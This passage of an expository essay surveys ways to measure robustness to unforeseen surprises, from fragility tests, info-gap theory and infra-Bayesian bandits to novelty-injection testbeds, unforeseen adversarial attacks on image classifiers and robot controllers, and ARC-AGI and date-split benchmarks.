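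Taleb and Douady formally define fragility using a breaking point *K* below the centre of the range of outcomes. Let *s* be the average shortfall below the centre, counting outcomes above the centre as zero, and let ξ be the part of *s* that comes from outcomes worse than *K*. Fragility is ∂ξ/∂*s*, the rate at which extreme losses grow as ordinary variability grows. They prove that, under certain conditions, a thing is more fragile than the source of stress acting on it if its losses accelerate as the stress gets worse. Checking for this acceleration is therefore a way to look for fragility without probabilities.

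One of their tests is to raise an airport's traffic by 10%, lower it by 10%, and compare the resulting delays. Suppose two policies for running an airport give these delays, in minutes, when the normal load is 100:

| Policy | Load 90 | Load 100 | Load 110 | Mean of the two outer delays | Excess over the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| B | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 0 |

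The excess is half the second difference, *f*(90) − 2*f*(100) + *f*(110). Policy A is three minutes faster on a normal day, but its delay grows far more when traffic rises than it shrinks when traffic falls. If the load is 90 or 110, with equal chances, on a fraction *q* of days and 100 on the rest, A's average delay is 12 + 8*q* minutes, which exceeds B's 15 minutes once *q* is above 3/8. The airport's managers can make this comparison without knowing whether a festival, a strike at another airport or something nobody has thought of will change the load.

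The same calculation can correct a forecast. In another of Taleb and Douady's examples, a government expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. These average 312.5 billion, so if unemployment is equally likely to be one point higher or lower than expected, the deficit forecast is 112.5 billion too low. They recommend that a bank that has tested itself against a 15% fall in the stock market repeat the test at 10% and 20%, and worry if its losses grow more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%.

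The test can work even with a poor model, because some errors cancel. If the airport's model understates every delay by five minutes, policy A's excess is still eight minutes. But the test covers only the range of values tried. Policy B might collapse at a load of 120, for example. Taleb and Douady therefore recommend repeating the test with larger steps. The result also depends on the scale used. One extra unit of earthquake magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. If a building's damage is proportional to energy, the test shows no curvature when earthquakes are measured by energy, but a great deal when they are measured by magnitude.

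Measuring curvature also fails to detect harm that is severe but grows in proportion to the change in a quantity. The forager's value for eating a mushroom falls in a straight line as *p*, the chance that it is deadly, rises. The values at *p* = 0, 0.001 and 0.002 are 1, −0.001 and −1.002. The mean of the outer two equals the middle one, so the second difference is zero, even though a tiny rise in *p* makes the meal a very bad bet. Taleb and Douady's full procedure would catch this because it measures how sensitive the result is to each quantity before looking for curvature. They claim that the procedure outperforms stress tests and other common measures of risk, but they support this mainly with arguments and examples.

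Some policies limit the loss whatever happens. An investor who keeps 80% of her money in safe assets can lose at most the other 20%, and a gambler can lose no more than the stake. Under Taleb and Douady's definition, both positions are robust beyond that limit, and neither person has to know what might cause the loss. An insured house is also robust under this definition, provided the insurer pays.

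### Info-gap theory and its critics

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory to measure how wrong a best estimate can be before a policy's results become unacceptable. Let *U*(*h*) be the set of conditions within a distance *h* of the best estimate, *L*(π, *u*) the loss from policy π under condition *u*, and *L*\* the largest acceptable loss. The policy's robustness is

*ĥ*(π) = max { *h* ≥ 0 : *L*(π, *u*) ≤ *L*\* for every *u* in *U*(*h*) }

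Suppose the airport's managers expect a load of 100 and will accept a delay of up to 16 minutes. If delays rise in a straight line between the measured points, policy A reaches this limit at a load of about 102.2 and policy B at 110, so their robustness is about 2.2 and 10. If the managers will accept only 14 minutes, A's robustness falls to about 1.1 and B has none, because its delay is 15 minutes even at the expected load. A stricter limit always reduces robustness, and it can change which policy is more robust.

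Ben-Haim, Demertzis and Van den End (2017), in *Fundamental uncertainty and unconventional monetary policy*, applied the method to the central banks of the euro area. They defined the loss as the distance of inflation and output from their desired levels, and *h* as the number of standard errors by which an economic model's coefficients might be off. They compared a simple model with three others that added financial stress, debt or both. With the coefficients at their best estimates, the model with debt alone gave the smallest loss in the first quarter, but the simple model did better once they required more robustness, and it was the most robust in nearly every comparison. The same robustness also required accepting a much larger loss in later quarters. In the model with both additions, tolerating coefficients that were off by three standard errors meant accepting a loss of 7.2 in the fourth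 quarter, 16.9 in the fifth and 164 in the eighth.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap theory, argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that it is only a special case of the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed around 1940. A game shows why. The planner chooses a distance *h*, and an opponent then chooses any condition within that distance. The planner scores *h* if the loss is acceptable and zero if it isn't. The highest score the planner can guarantee is the info-gap robustness.

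Ben-Haim and colleagues defend a distinction between info-gap theory and maximin. They say maximin requires a policymaker to specify the worst outcome, yet the worst events are rare and therefore poorly understood. Info-gap theory doesn't need a worst case because the sets *U*(*h*) can grow without limit. They also value it for showing how much robustness a policymaker gives up by aiming higher. These are good reasons to use info-gap theory, but they don't refute Sniedovich's mathematical point, because the calculation still has the form of a maximin even though the planner supplies a minimum standard instead of an outer limit.

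Sniedovich's other main objection is more serious for unknown unknowns. In *Fooled by local robustness*, he argues that info-gap theory examines only the neighbourhood of the best estimate and is therefore unsuitable when the estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose one plan fails only at loads between 105 and 106, and another fails at every load above 107. With a best estimate of 100, the first has a robustness of 5 and the second has 7, although the first works at almost every load. Letting *U*(*h*) grow without limit doesn't help, because the calculation stops at the first failure. The method is more reasonable if a policy keeps failing as conditions get worse once it has begun to fail, as policy A probably would. Even then, a surprise may be far from the estimate.

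Sniedovich also criticises a model that the ecologists Brendan Wintle, Michael Runge and Sarah Bekessy use to divide a budget between monitoring known problems and looking out for unforeseen ones. In simplified form, the model includes an expected loss of *fC*(1 − *p*), where *f* is the chance that an unforeseen threat arises, *C* is the cost that discovering it would avert, and *p* is the chance of discovering it. He objects that nobody can estimate these numbers for a threat that nobody has conceived of. A planner could still use the formula to find a break-even point. If extra monitoring costs $100,000 and raises *p* by 0.2, it is worthwhile when *fC* exceeds $500,000, for example when there is a 5% chance of a threat and discovering it would avert more than $10 million in losses. The planner would still need some other reason to believe that *fC* is that large.

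### Why robustness measures disagree

Planners who don't trust any single estimate often test policies against a wide range of scenarios. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) describe this approach to "deep uncertainty", where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how it will change or how much each outcome matters. They leave info-gap theory out of their comparison because it measures robustness only locally. It also assumes that uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor.

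*Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives an example with three dikes and three amounts of sea-level rise. The first three columns of figures below show each dike's net benefit in millions of dollars. Regret is again the shortfall from the best choice, which here is the best dike for the same sea-level rise.

| Dike | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Worst case | Mean | Largest regret | Share of scenarios worth at least $1 million |
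|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 2 | −6 | −6 | 1.7 | 14 | 2/3 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7 | 3/3 |
| High | −2 | 3 | 8 | −2 | 3.0 | 11 | 2/3 |

The medium dike has the best worst case, the smallest maximum regret and the largest share of satisfactory scenarios. The high dike has the best mean, and someone who looks only at the best case would choose the low one. The share of satisfactory scenarios, known as a satisficing measure, also depends on what counts as satisfactory. If a dike has to be worth at least $3 million, the medium and high dikes tie, and at $4 million all three tie.

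McPhail and colleagues explain such disagreements by breaking each measure into three steps. A planner first decides whether to use the raw results, the regrets or only whether each result is good enough. The planner then chooses which scenarios to count, such as the worst one or all of them, and finally combines the results, for example by taking their mean. Two measures tend to agree if their steps are similar, or if the same policy does better in every scenario. Neither condition holds here, and the low dike is $11 million better than the high one if the sea rises a little but $14 million worse if it rises a lot.

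Robustness measures can rank two policies differently even when one is better in every scenario, because some measures penalise variation. A policy that yields 2, 2 and 10 in three scenarios is better in each than one that yields 1, 1 and 1, but its results vary more, so a measure based only on variance ranks it lower. McPhail and colleagues note that variance treats good and bad departures from the mean alike.

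Doss-Gollin points out that these measures don't avoid probabilities. In his example, the same dike is satisfactory in 70% of 1,000 scenarios drawn evenly from a sea-level rise of 0 to 2 metres, but in 90% if the scenarios cluster between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. The percentage goes up because the second sample gives more weight to moderate rises. In 2023 Doss-Gollin and Klaus Keller proposed stating such weights openly and calling a policy robust only if it does well under several sets of them. Planners can also use software such as the *rapid.robustness.analysis package* to compare how policies rank under different measures and sets of scenarios.

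Changing the weights on the original three scenarios can't make up for a missing one, because the missing scenario always has a weight of zero. Suppose nobody has considered a storm in which the dike traps rainwater on the town's side, leaving the low, medium and high dikes worth 0, −1 and −10. If this scenario is added with the same weight as the others, the high dike's mean falls from 3 to −0.25 and the medium dike has the best mean, at 1.75.

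### Choosing by the worst of a set of probabilities

One can also apply the worst-case rule to probabilities instead of outcomes. A decision-maker who can't settle on one probability distribution keeps a set of them, calculates each policy's expected value under every distribution in the set, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected value is highest:

choose π to maximise min *E*ₘ[reward from π], where *m* ranges over the set

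Infra-Bayesianism, introduced by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel in 2020, builds on this rule and adds a method for updating such sets consistently as evidence arrives. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested it on a "bandit", an imaginary slot machine with two arms. Each arm pays 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. These probabilities may change before every pull, and an opponent may be choosing them.

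The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second arm because it guarantees an average of at least 0.4, whereas the first guarantees only 0.3. If the first arm pays with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm. But an agent that always pulled the first arm could lose as much as 0.5 per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling the second arm even if the first keeps doing better, because an opponent could be making the first arm look better to mislead it.

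This result doesn't show that ordinary Bayesian reasoning fails. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, some of which pulled the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread her belief evenly over the allowed range would also choose the second arm, since its average chance would be 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first.

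Their other bandit experiment shows more clearly how caution can help or hurt. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a "risky" world the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both safe and risky worlds possible and assigns no probability to either. The table gives the median total regret relative to someone who knew which world it was. The Bayesian agents here always choose the arm with the higher expected value.

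| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that follows from a badly wrong prior, but when nearly all worlds are safe it gives up far more reward than the Bayesian. A Bayesian with an accurate prior does as well or better on median regret in both settings.

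Both experiments concern unknown probabilities, not unknown outcomes. In the first, the guarantee holds whatever mechanism sets the arms' probabilities, including one nobody has imagined, as long as the probabilities stay within the stated ranges and each arm's reward is always 0 or 1. In the second, the agent avoids the trap because its programmers included risky worlds among its hypotheses. If they had left those worlds out, its worst case would have been a safe world, and it would have had no reason to be cautious.

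### Keeping options open

Another way to prepare for surprises is to leave later choices open. The economist David Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) considers a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If she is unsure of her future tastes, she may prefer the menu {*a*, *b*} to either {*a*} or {*b*} alone, whereas if she is sure, she gains nothing from having more than her favourite on the menu.

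Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse, and that if adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, adding them to an even larger menu makes that no better either. He proved that the person then chooses as if the value of a menu *M* were

*V*(*M*) = Σ max *U*(*a*, *s*)

where the maximum is over the items *a* on the menu and the sum is over a set of states *s*. Nobody gives Kreps a list of these states. He constructs them from the person's choices among menus. In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992), he suggested that they could stand for contingencies that the person herself can't describe.

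Suppose the forager can settle by the wood, by the river, or halfway between them, where she can decide each week which to visit. In one state the wood provides ten meals a week and the river four, and in another the wood provides two and the river eight. If the states are equally likely, she averages six meals a week by either one. From the halfway point she can always choose the better place, so she averages nine. She should therefore be willing to give up to three meals a week to live there. She may have no idea what would ruin the wood, and only feel that she might one day prefer the river.

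The same calculation applies to the dikes. If the three sea levels are equally likely, choosing the best dike for each level gives an average benefit of $7 million, while the best single choice made now gives $3 million. Waiting to learn the sea level before choosing would therefore be worth up to $4 million, minus any flood damage in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument for delaying irreversible developments.

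The theorem describes a person's taste for flexibility but, as with aversion to ignorance, doesn't show how much flexibility she ought to want. In Kreps's original version, several sets of states can also explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini largely removed this ambiguity in 2001 by including menus of gambles. In practice, an option helps only if it is still usable after the surprise. The forager's halfway house, for example, is no use if a flood cuts off both the wood and the river.

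### When the surprise comes through a variable nobody changed

Policy B looked robust because its delays barely changed when the managers varied the load. Suppose its steady performance depends on a computer that schedules every landing, and the computer fails on a day when the load is exactly 100. The curvature test did not reveal this risk because the managers varied only the load. An info-gap calculation based on the load would have missed it too.

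Taleb and Douady acknowledge that their test can't detect when a model omits an important variable. They add that models more often contain too many variables than too few, but that doesn't help if the missing variable causes the disaster. The test also doesn't measure robustness as Erica Jen defines it. Capano and Woo (2016), in *Resilience and robustness in policy design*, quote her view that robustness concerns changes in a system's composition, its structure or the basic assumptions about its environment, not fluctuations in its inputs or parameters. For example, more traffic at an airport is a fluctuation in an input, while losing the scheduling computer changes the system itself.

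The managers could respond by varying something closer to the harm. If they reduce the number of landings per hour, they cover the failed computer along with fog, a strike and many causes they haven't thought of. They could even add 30 minutes to every delay, which would cover every cause of a 30-minute delay. But this wouldn't help them choose between the policies, because the same event might delay flights by 30 minutes under one policy and by five under the other. To compare policies, they have to apply the same disturbance to both and let each policy determine the harm. The closer the disturbance is to the harm, the more causes it covers, but the more likely it is that its size depends on the policy.

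The forager and her neighbour face this difficulty too. They could ask what would happen if more mushrooms were poisonous, or if there were fewer of the familiar kinds, without thinking of a new variety or a blight. But to decide which policy is more robust, they would have to judge what rise in poisoning is comparable to a given fall in supply. They would also miss the mushroom that reacts with wine if they tested only whether mushrooms were poisonous when eaten alone.

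Planners can look for some missing variables by removing each thing a policy relies on, one at a time. A town that does this on paper may find that all its flood pumps depend on the same power station, and it can install a generator without knowing what might stop the station. The check covers changes in a system's composition as well as in its inputs, but planners can only remove things they have listed. If nobody has recorded that the generator and the power station both draw cooling water from the river that floods, the town will count the generator as an independent source of power.

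## Testing policies against surprises hidden from their designers

Nobody in the town had recorded that the generator relied on the river, but an engineer at the power company might have known. If she designed the town's next flood exercise, she could cut both sources of power at once and see how the town coped. Such a test is the most direct reply to the paradox of measurement, because the engineer has anticipated a condition that the people who wrote the plan have not.

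Let *D* be the set of conditions that a policy's designers have thought of, and *T* the set that outside testers can think of. The testers draw their conditions from the part of *T* outside *D*. If the designers hear about one of these conditions before they settle the policy, it moves into *D* and is no longer a surprise. The testers cannot test conditions outside both sets, and the paradox still applies to those.

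### Chollet's standard

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the computer scientist François Chollet (2019) turned this reply into a standard for testing artificial intelligence. He distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations that the system has not met, from developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met.

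Suppose a programmer builds an artificial forager and knows that the test will include a blight, so he adds an instruction to try new kinds of food whenever the familiar ones disappear. If the program survives a blight without having encountered one before, it has shown system-centric generalisation, but the programmer had anticipated the blight. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests descended from Chollet's work, says that if a system has extensive built-in knowledge that people lack about a task, its score becomes "a measure of the developer's cleverness".

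Training data can have the same effect. Chollet argues that unlimited data lets developers train a system to almost any level of skill at a given task. A program that has practised in a million simulated woods, some of them blighted, may cope with the blight in the test and still fail at anything its makers did not simulate. He therefore wants testers to consider what a system knew and practised beforehand, as well as its score.

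Chollet defines local generalisation as coping with known unknowns within one task, and broad generalisation as coping with unknown unknowns across a wide category of related tasks. One of his examples of broad generalisation is a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. This test needs little secrecy, because no developer has seen every kitchen. But the developers know that the robot will face a kitchen, so only the details can surprise them.

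The standard is hard to check. A developer may have planned for a situation she has never encountered. The tester also needs to know what the developers have seen. She could ask the few people who wrote a flood plan, but the developers of a program trained on billions of web pages may not know what those pages contained.

### Injecting a novelty

A common way to run such a test is to let a policy settle into one world and then change the world. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, set out the procedure for the pogo-stick game that the earlier agent RAPid-Learn also played. It has four phases:

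1. **Training.** The agent practises in the original world until it reliably makes the pogo stick. The agents that relied entirely on trial and error needed 4 million steps.
2. **Injection.** The testers change something, for example so that only an axe will break a tree, and measure the agent's success at once.
3. **Adaptation.** The agent practises in the changed world.
4. **Evaluation.** The testers measure its success again after a set time, or when it has met a standard fixed beforehand.

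The procedure measures the success rate before the change, the immediate loss of success, the time the agent takes to adapt, the success rate after adapting, and the change in task completion time. If an agent succeeds every time before the change and 31% of the time just after it, the immediate loss is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69.

Goel and colleagues compared two main types of agent. One started with the behaviour it had learned before the world changed and continued learning from there. The other, based on RAPid-Learn, planned from a written description of the world and used trial and error only when a step in its plan failed. The table gives averages over ten runs for the basic version of each.

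| Novelty | Immediate loss, planner | Immediate loss, learner | Steps to adapt, planner | Steps to adapt, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an axe breaks trees | 0.69 | 1.00 | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| The trader deals only from one square away | 0.50 | 0.94 | 96,480 | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the oak logs | 0.41 | 1.00 | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 1.00 | 1.00 | 252,000 | 127,200 |

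After adapting, both agents succeeded at least 92% of the time in all four cases. Goel and colleagues write that the planners adapted faster to every novelty, but by their figures the basic learner adapted to the fire in about half the time. The planner's solutions were also slower to carry out. After the axe novelty, it needed nearly twice as much extra time per pogo stick as the learner did.

A fifth novelty was a chest holding all the ingredients. It didn't harm the learners, and they finished very slightly sooner. The planner got no score, because it investigates only when something goes wrong, and the chest doesn't make its plan fail. A test that recorded only drops in success would miss this weakness.

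The immediate loss is the closest of these measures to robustness. The time to adapt matters when mistakes do little harm, but an agent can't make 68,000 attempts if a single mistake could kill it, as when a forager eats a deadly mushroom. Goel and colleagues also note that a robot in the real world seldom gets so much practice.

The experiment also falls short of Chollet's standard in two ways. The same team wrote the novelties and adapted the agents to handle novelty, so the surprises were hidden from the agents but not from their designers. And when a new object appeared, the software automatically added it to what the learner could observe, along with any new actions. This turned an unknown unknown into a known one before the test began, so the learner only had to work out what to do about it.

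### Results from DARPA's novelty levels

Researchers in open-world learning, which DARPA's SAIL-ON programme supported, usually run many such trials, each with a series of normal tasks followed by novel ones. Gamage and colleagues used the programme's eight levels of novelty to design a testbed in the video game Angry Birds, in which players launch birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They combined eight novelties with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to make 40 types of novel task. A tester can therefore check whether an agent that copes with a novelty when objects roll also copes with it when they fall.

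The tests compared 11 agents, including one that acted at random, with human players. The humans did far better than any of the agents. Some agents that played the normal game well did much worse once a novelty appeared, and those that could adapt generally took longer than people did. These results come from one game and don't cover the whole DARPA programme. The human scores show that the tasks were possible, but the players had a lifetime's experience of things that roll and fall, which Chollet would want to take into account.

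Gamage and colleagues made sure that no agent could solve a novel task by avoiding the novelty. As they acknowledge, this makes the novelty trivial to detect, since an agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working. The mushroom that reacts with wine is harder to detect, because the forager's old habits still work at every meal without wine. A policy could therefore do well in such trials and still be slow to notice a surprise that appears only occasionally.

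### Attacks that a defence was not trained on

There is an older experiment on whether a defence against one threat helps against others. An image classifier, a program that names what is in a photograph, can make confident mistakes when someone alters the photograph slightly in the right way. Researchers learned to defend classifiers by training them on altered photographs, but most then tested them only on the same kind of alteration. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested them on other kinds too, using the ImageNet-UA benchmark.

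The usual attack limits the L∞ norm of the change, meaning it may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. Another common attack limits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot. Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers against eight attacks in all, and counted six of them as unforeseen for any defence trained only against L∞ or L2. Four of the six were new, including one that covers the photograph with artificial snow and adjusts the flakes until the classifier makes a mistake.

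The score for an attack *A* combines six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆:

UAR(*A*) = 100 × Σ Acc(*A*, εₖ) / Σ ATA(*A*, εₖ)

Acc is the share of attacked photographs that the classifier gets right, and ATA is the best accuracy that the team reached by training against *A*. A score of 100 therefore means that the defence did as well as one whose makers knew the attack. The score is useful for surprises of unequal difficulty because it separates the effect of not knowing the attack from the difficulty of defending against it.

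| Training | Score against L∞ attack | Mean score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences gave "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That is somewhat harsher than their figures justify, since the best defence did about half as well as defences made with knowledge of each attack. The two L∞ rows are more worrying, because stronger training raised the score on the familiar attack by 17 points but lowered it on the unfamiliar ones by about five. Lehman and colleagues feared that training hard against specified risks can increase unspecified ones, and this result is a measured case of that.

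A 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, enlarged the collection to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them the team's own, and used eight for the main test. The new score is the mean accuracy over those eight attacks at medium strength. A standard ResNet-50 classifier correctly labelled 76.1% of ordinary photographs but only 1.6% of attacked ones. Accuracy on attacked photographs rose to 10.0% with training against L∞ attacks and to 13.9% with training against L2 attacks, but both defences reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs to about 55%.

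Larger and newer classifiers did better without any such defence. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 19.2% on the eight attacks, even though the ordinary L∞ attack fooled it every time. The best, DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of images, scored 27.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that combining defences helped. On a set of small images, adding a method that mixes complex patterns into the training pictures raised the score of one L∞ defence from 37.3% to 45.1%. The early finding that defences helped little therefore applies to a particular set of defences, and both general progress and better methods later improved on their results.

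The mean also hides large differences between attacks. When the attack covered photographs with coloured polygons, DINOv2 classified 46.2% of them correctly, compared with 2.5% for a ConvNeXt classifier trained against L∞ attacks. When the attack added snow, the ConvNeXt classifier did better, with 30.2% correct compared with 14.2% for DINOv2. Which policy is better therefore depends on which surprise comes, as it did with the blight and the deadly variety.

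The attacks also stop being unforeseen once developers can read about them. Four of the eight main attacks in the revision had appeared in the earlier version, and the team released the code for all nineteen. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid training a defence on the eight and leave the other eleven for developers to adjust their defences with, but developers who know about the eight can still design defences with them in mind.

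### Fitting the surprise to the policy

A test with a fixed list of attacks may also miss the one that would defeat a given policy. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) examined this in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, using simulated robots that learn to run or hop. An attacker can alter each of the robot's sensor readings by up to a fixed amount. In the method they studied most closely, the attacker learns which wrong movement would do the most damage at each moment, then looks for false readings that would make the robot move that way.

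This attacker has its own settings, such as how fast it learns. Andam and colleagues tried 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences and treated each combination as a separate attacker. They picked out the strongest 5% against each defence, about 22 attackers, and compared these groups by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of attackers two groups share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two groups of 22 that share four attackers, for example, have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The measured similarities were low, so the attackers that did most damage to one defence were often ineffective against another.

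A defence can therefore look robust because nobody has tried the right attacker on it. The team also used two other attack methods, training 2,328 attackers per policy in total, compared with between 30 and 200 in most earlier work. One defence normally earned 5,781 points on a two-legged walking task. The strongest attacker from one method reduced its score only to 4,701, but the strongest from another reduced it to 1,624.

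The ranking of policies also depends on how the tester combines the results. When Andam and colleagues ranked five policies by their average result over all 432 attackers, a policy that sometimes failed catastrophically came first, ahead of one that never did. They recommend looking at the worst result, or at the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. The choice of percentage can also change the ranking. On the walking task, their own method did better against the worst 2% of attackers, but an older method did better over a somewhat wider group.

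All 432 attackers use one method, and all tamper with sensor readings within a limit the designers knew, so the test is narrower than it sounds. None of them breaks a leg or tilts the floor. Andam and colleagues also used all of the attackers to choose the final version of each defence, then reported how it did against those same attackers. They searched hard for the worst case of a threat they had already described. That is a good way to expose false confidence, but it does not test developer-aware generalisation.

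### The ARC-AGI tests

The best-known attempt to meet Chollet's standard is his own series of tests. In the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles back. In January 2025 Lehman and colleagues cited AI systems' difficulty with such puzzles as a sign of their blindness to the unknown. That evidence is now out of date, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5%.

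The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small interactive worlds, like simple video games, whose rules and goal the solver has to discover. People can solve all of them. The table shows the best scores on worlds that the foundation doesn't publish. The scores come from its reports *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

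| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider-adapted harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, for instance by passing on what happens in the game and recording earlier moves. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare models on equal terms. The adapted harness includes features that OpenAI, the maker of GPT-6 Astra, designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The two September scores date from the same day, so the 37-point gap between them reflects the different software around the model, not progress over time. By Chollet's standard, any credit for that software belongs at least partly to its developers.

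The rise on the standard harness, from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months, is harder to interpret. The test worlds are unpublished, so a model can't have reached 62.7% merely by memorising the published examples, and must be able to work out rules it hasn't seen before. But after March every developer knew that the surprises would be small interactive worlds, and could build thousands of similar ones for practice. The scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from such practice and how much from a more general ability.

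Earlier results suggest that familiarity with the format may matter a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1. A preview version of the same model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and planning, which the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 don't. Still, near-perfect performance on unseen puzzles of one kind did not guarantee even modest success on unseen problems of another.

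The March and September scores therefore measure somewhat different things. Both models faced new worlds. The format was also fairly new in March, but by September the later model's developers had had months to study it. To find out whether the later model is also more robust to unfamiliar formats, the testers would have to invent another format that people find about as difficult, and score the model before its developers could prepare.

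### Tests split by date

Testers who can't hide test conditions from a policy's designers can fix the policy on a certain date and score it only on later events. The designers can't have seen those events, and the testers don't have to imagine them, so a date-split test can include conditions outside both *D* and *T*.

The policy has to be fixed before its designers learn of the surprises. Suppose a town's engineers write a flood plan today, using only records up to 1990, and test it on the floods since. They know about the later floods, and that knowledge may still affect what they put in the plan. A plan written in 1990 would give a fairer test.

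Kaufmann and colleagues mention a naturally occurring case, in which online advertisers alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation. A tester could freeze an ad blocker in January and try it on advertisements from June, which would include changes made by people who had an incentive to find its weaknesses.

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *MathArena*, testing them on mathematics competitions as soon as the organisers released the problems. They found strong signs that models had already seen problems from one widely used 2024 competition, which would have made their earlier scores on it misleading. The first ARC-AGI-3 result is a later example. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 0.50% on the test, which came out in March. The organisers had shown a few sample games the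 year before, so the test was not entirely new.

A cutoff date guarantees that the test events are new, but not that they are surprising. Next year's competition will have new algebra and geometry problems, but they will be much like last year's. If surprises that matter to the town arrive independently, once in 20 years on average, the chance that a two-year test includes at least one is 1 − e^−0.1, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the score measures how well the plan handles ordinary weather. The testers could score only the surprising events, but they would have to judge in hindsight what people could have foreseen.

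They also have to decide in advance what to record. In a forecasting contest, somebody has to write the questions before the events happen. Something nobody imagined can change the right answer to one of those questions, but nobody will have written a question about it. If the town scores its plan only by the depth of water in the streets, the score won't show that the flood has poisoned the wells.

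### What a good score licenses

Suppose testers draw *n* hidden tests independently from the surprises they can imagine. A policy that would fail a fraction *f* of those surprises has a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of passing every test. If *f* is 45%, the policy has about a 5% chance of passing all of five tests. It has the same chance of passing all of 20 tests if *f* is about 14%, and all of 100 tests if *f* is about 3%.

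Only separate surprises count towards *n*. A forager who refuses the same new variety 1,000 times has passed only one test. Similarly, 432 versions of one attack method support a much weaker conclusion than 432 unrelated dangers would. The five novelties in NovelGym are too few to support a general claim about any of the agents.

Even with a very large *n*, the test covers only the pool of surprises that the testers drew from, weighted by how often they thought of each. Testers who trained together may overlook the same dangers. The power company's engineer would think of the river, but perhaps not of an illness that keeps the pump operators at home. Adding a doctor and a farmer to the panel would enlarge *T*, though nobody could say by how much.

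The result also applies only to policies whose designers didn't know the surprises, so the test can't be reused on new policies once the testers publish those surprises. Repeated testing can make the results unreliable even if nobody publishes the surprises. Suppose the testers keep ten surprises secret and tell designers only whether a policy passed all ten. A policy with an even chance of passing each one would pass all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If designers submit 1,000 such policies, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will pass by luck, and its designers may then present it as robust. Testers can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts and by retesting any policy that passes with surprises they have not used before.

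By keeping the surprises secret, the engineer also leaves the towns exposed to dangers she could have warned them about. She can use the river to compare their plans only until she tells them about it. They can then buy generators that need no river water, and she will have to test them with something else.

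## Survival over time as the test of robustness

The engineer can test the towns only against surprises that somebody has thought of. But droughts, diseases and new enemies arise without anyone designing them, and a way of living that has lasted a million years has survived a great many. Its record of survival might therefore measure robustness while avoiding the paradox, because nobody has to state the test conditions. Lehman and colleagues find this kind of test in evolution.

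### Diversify-and-filter

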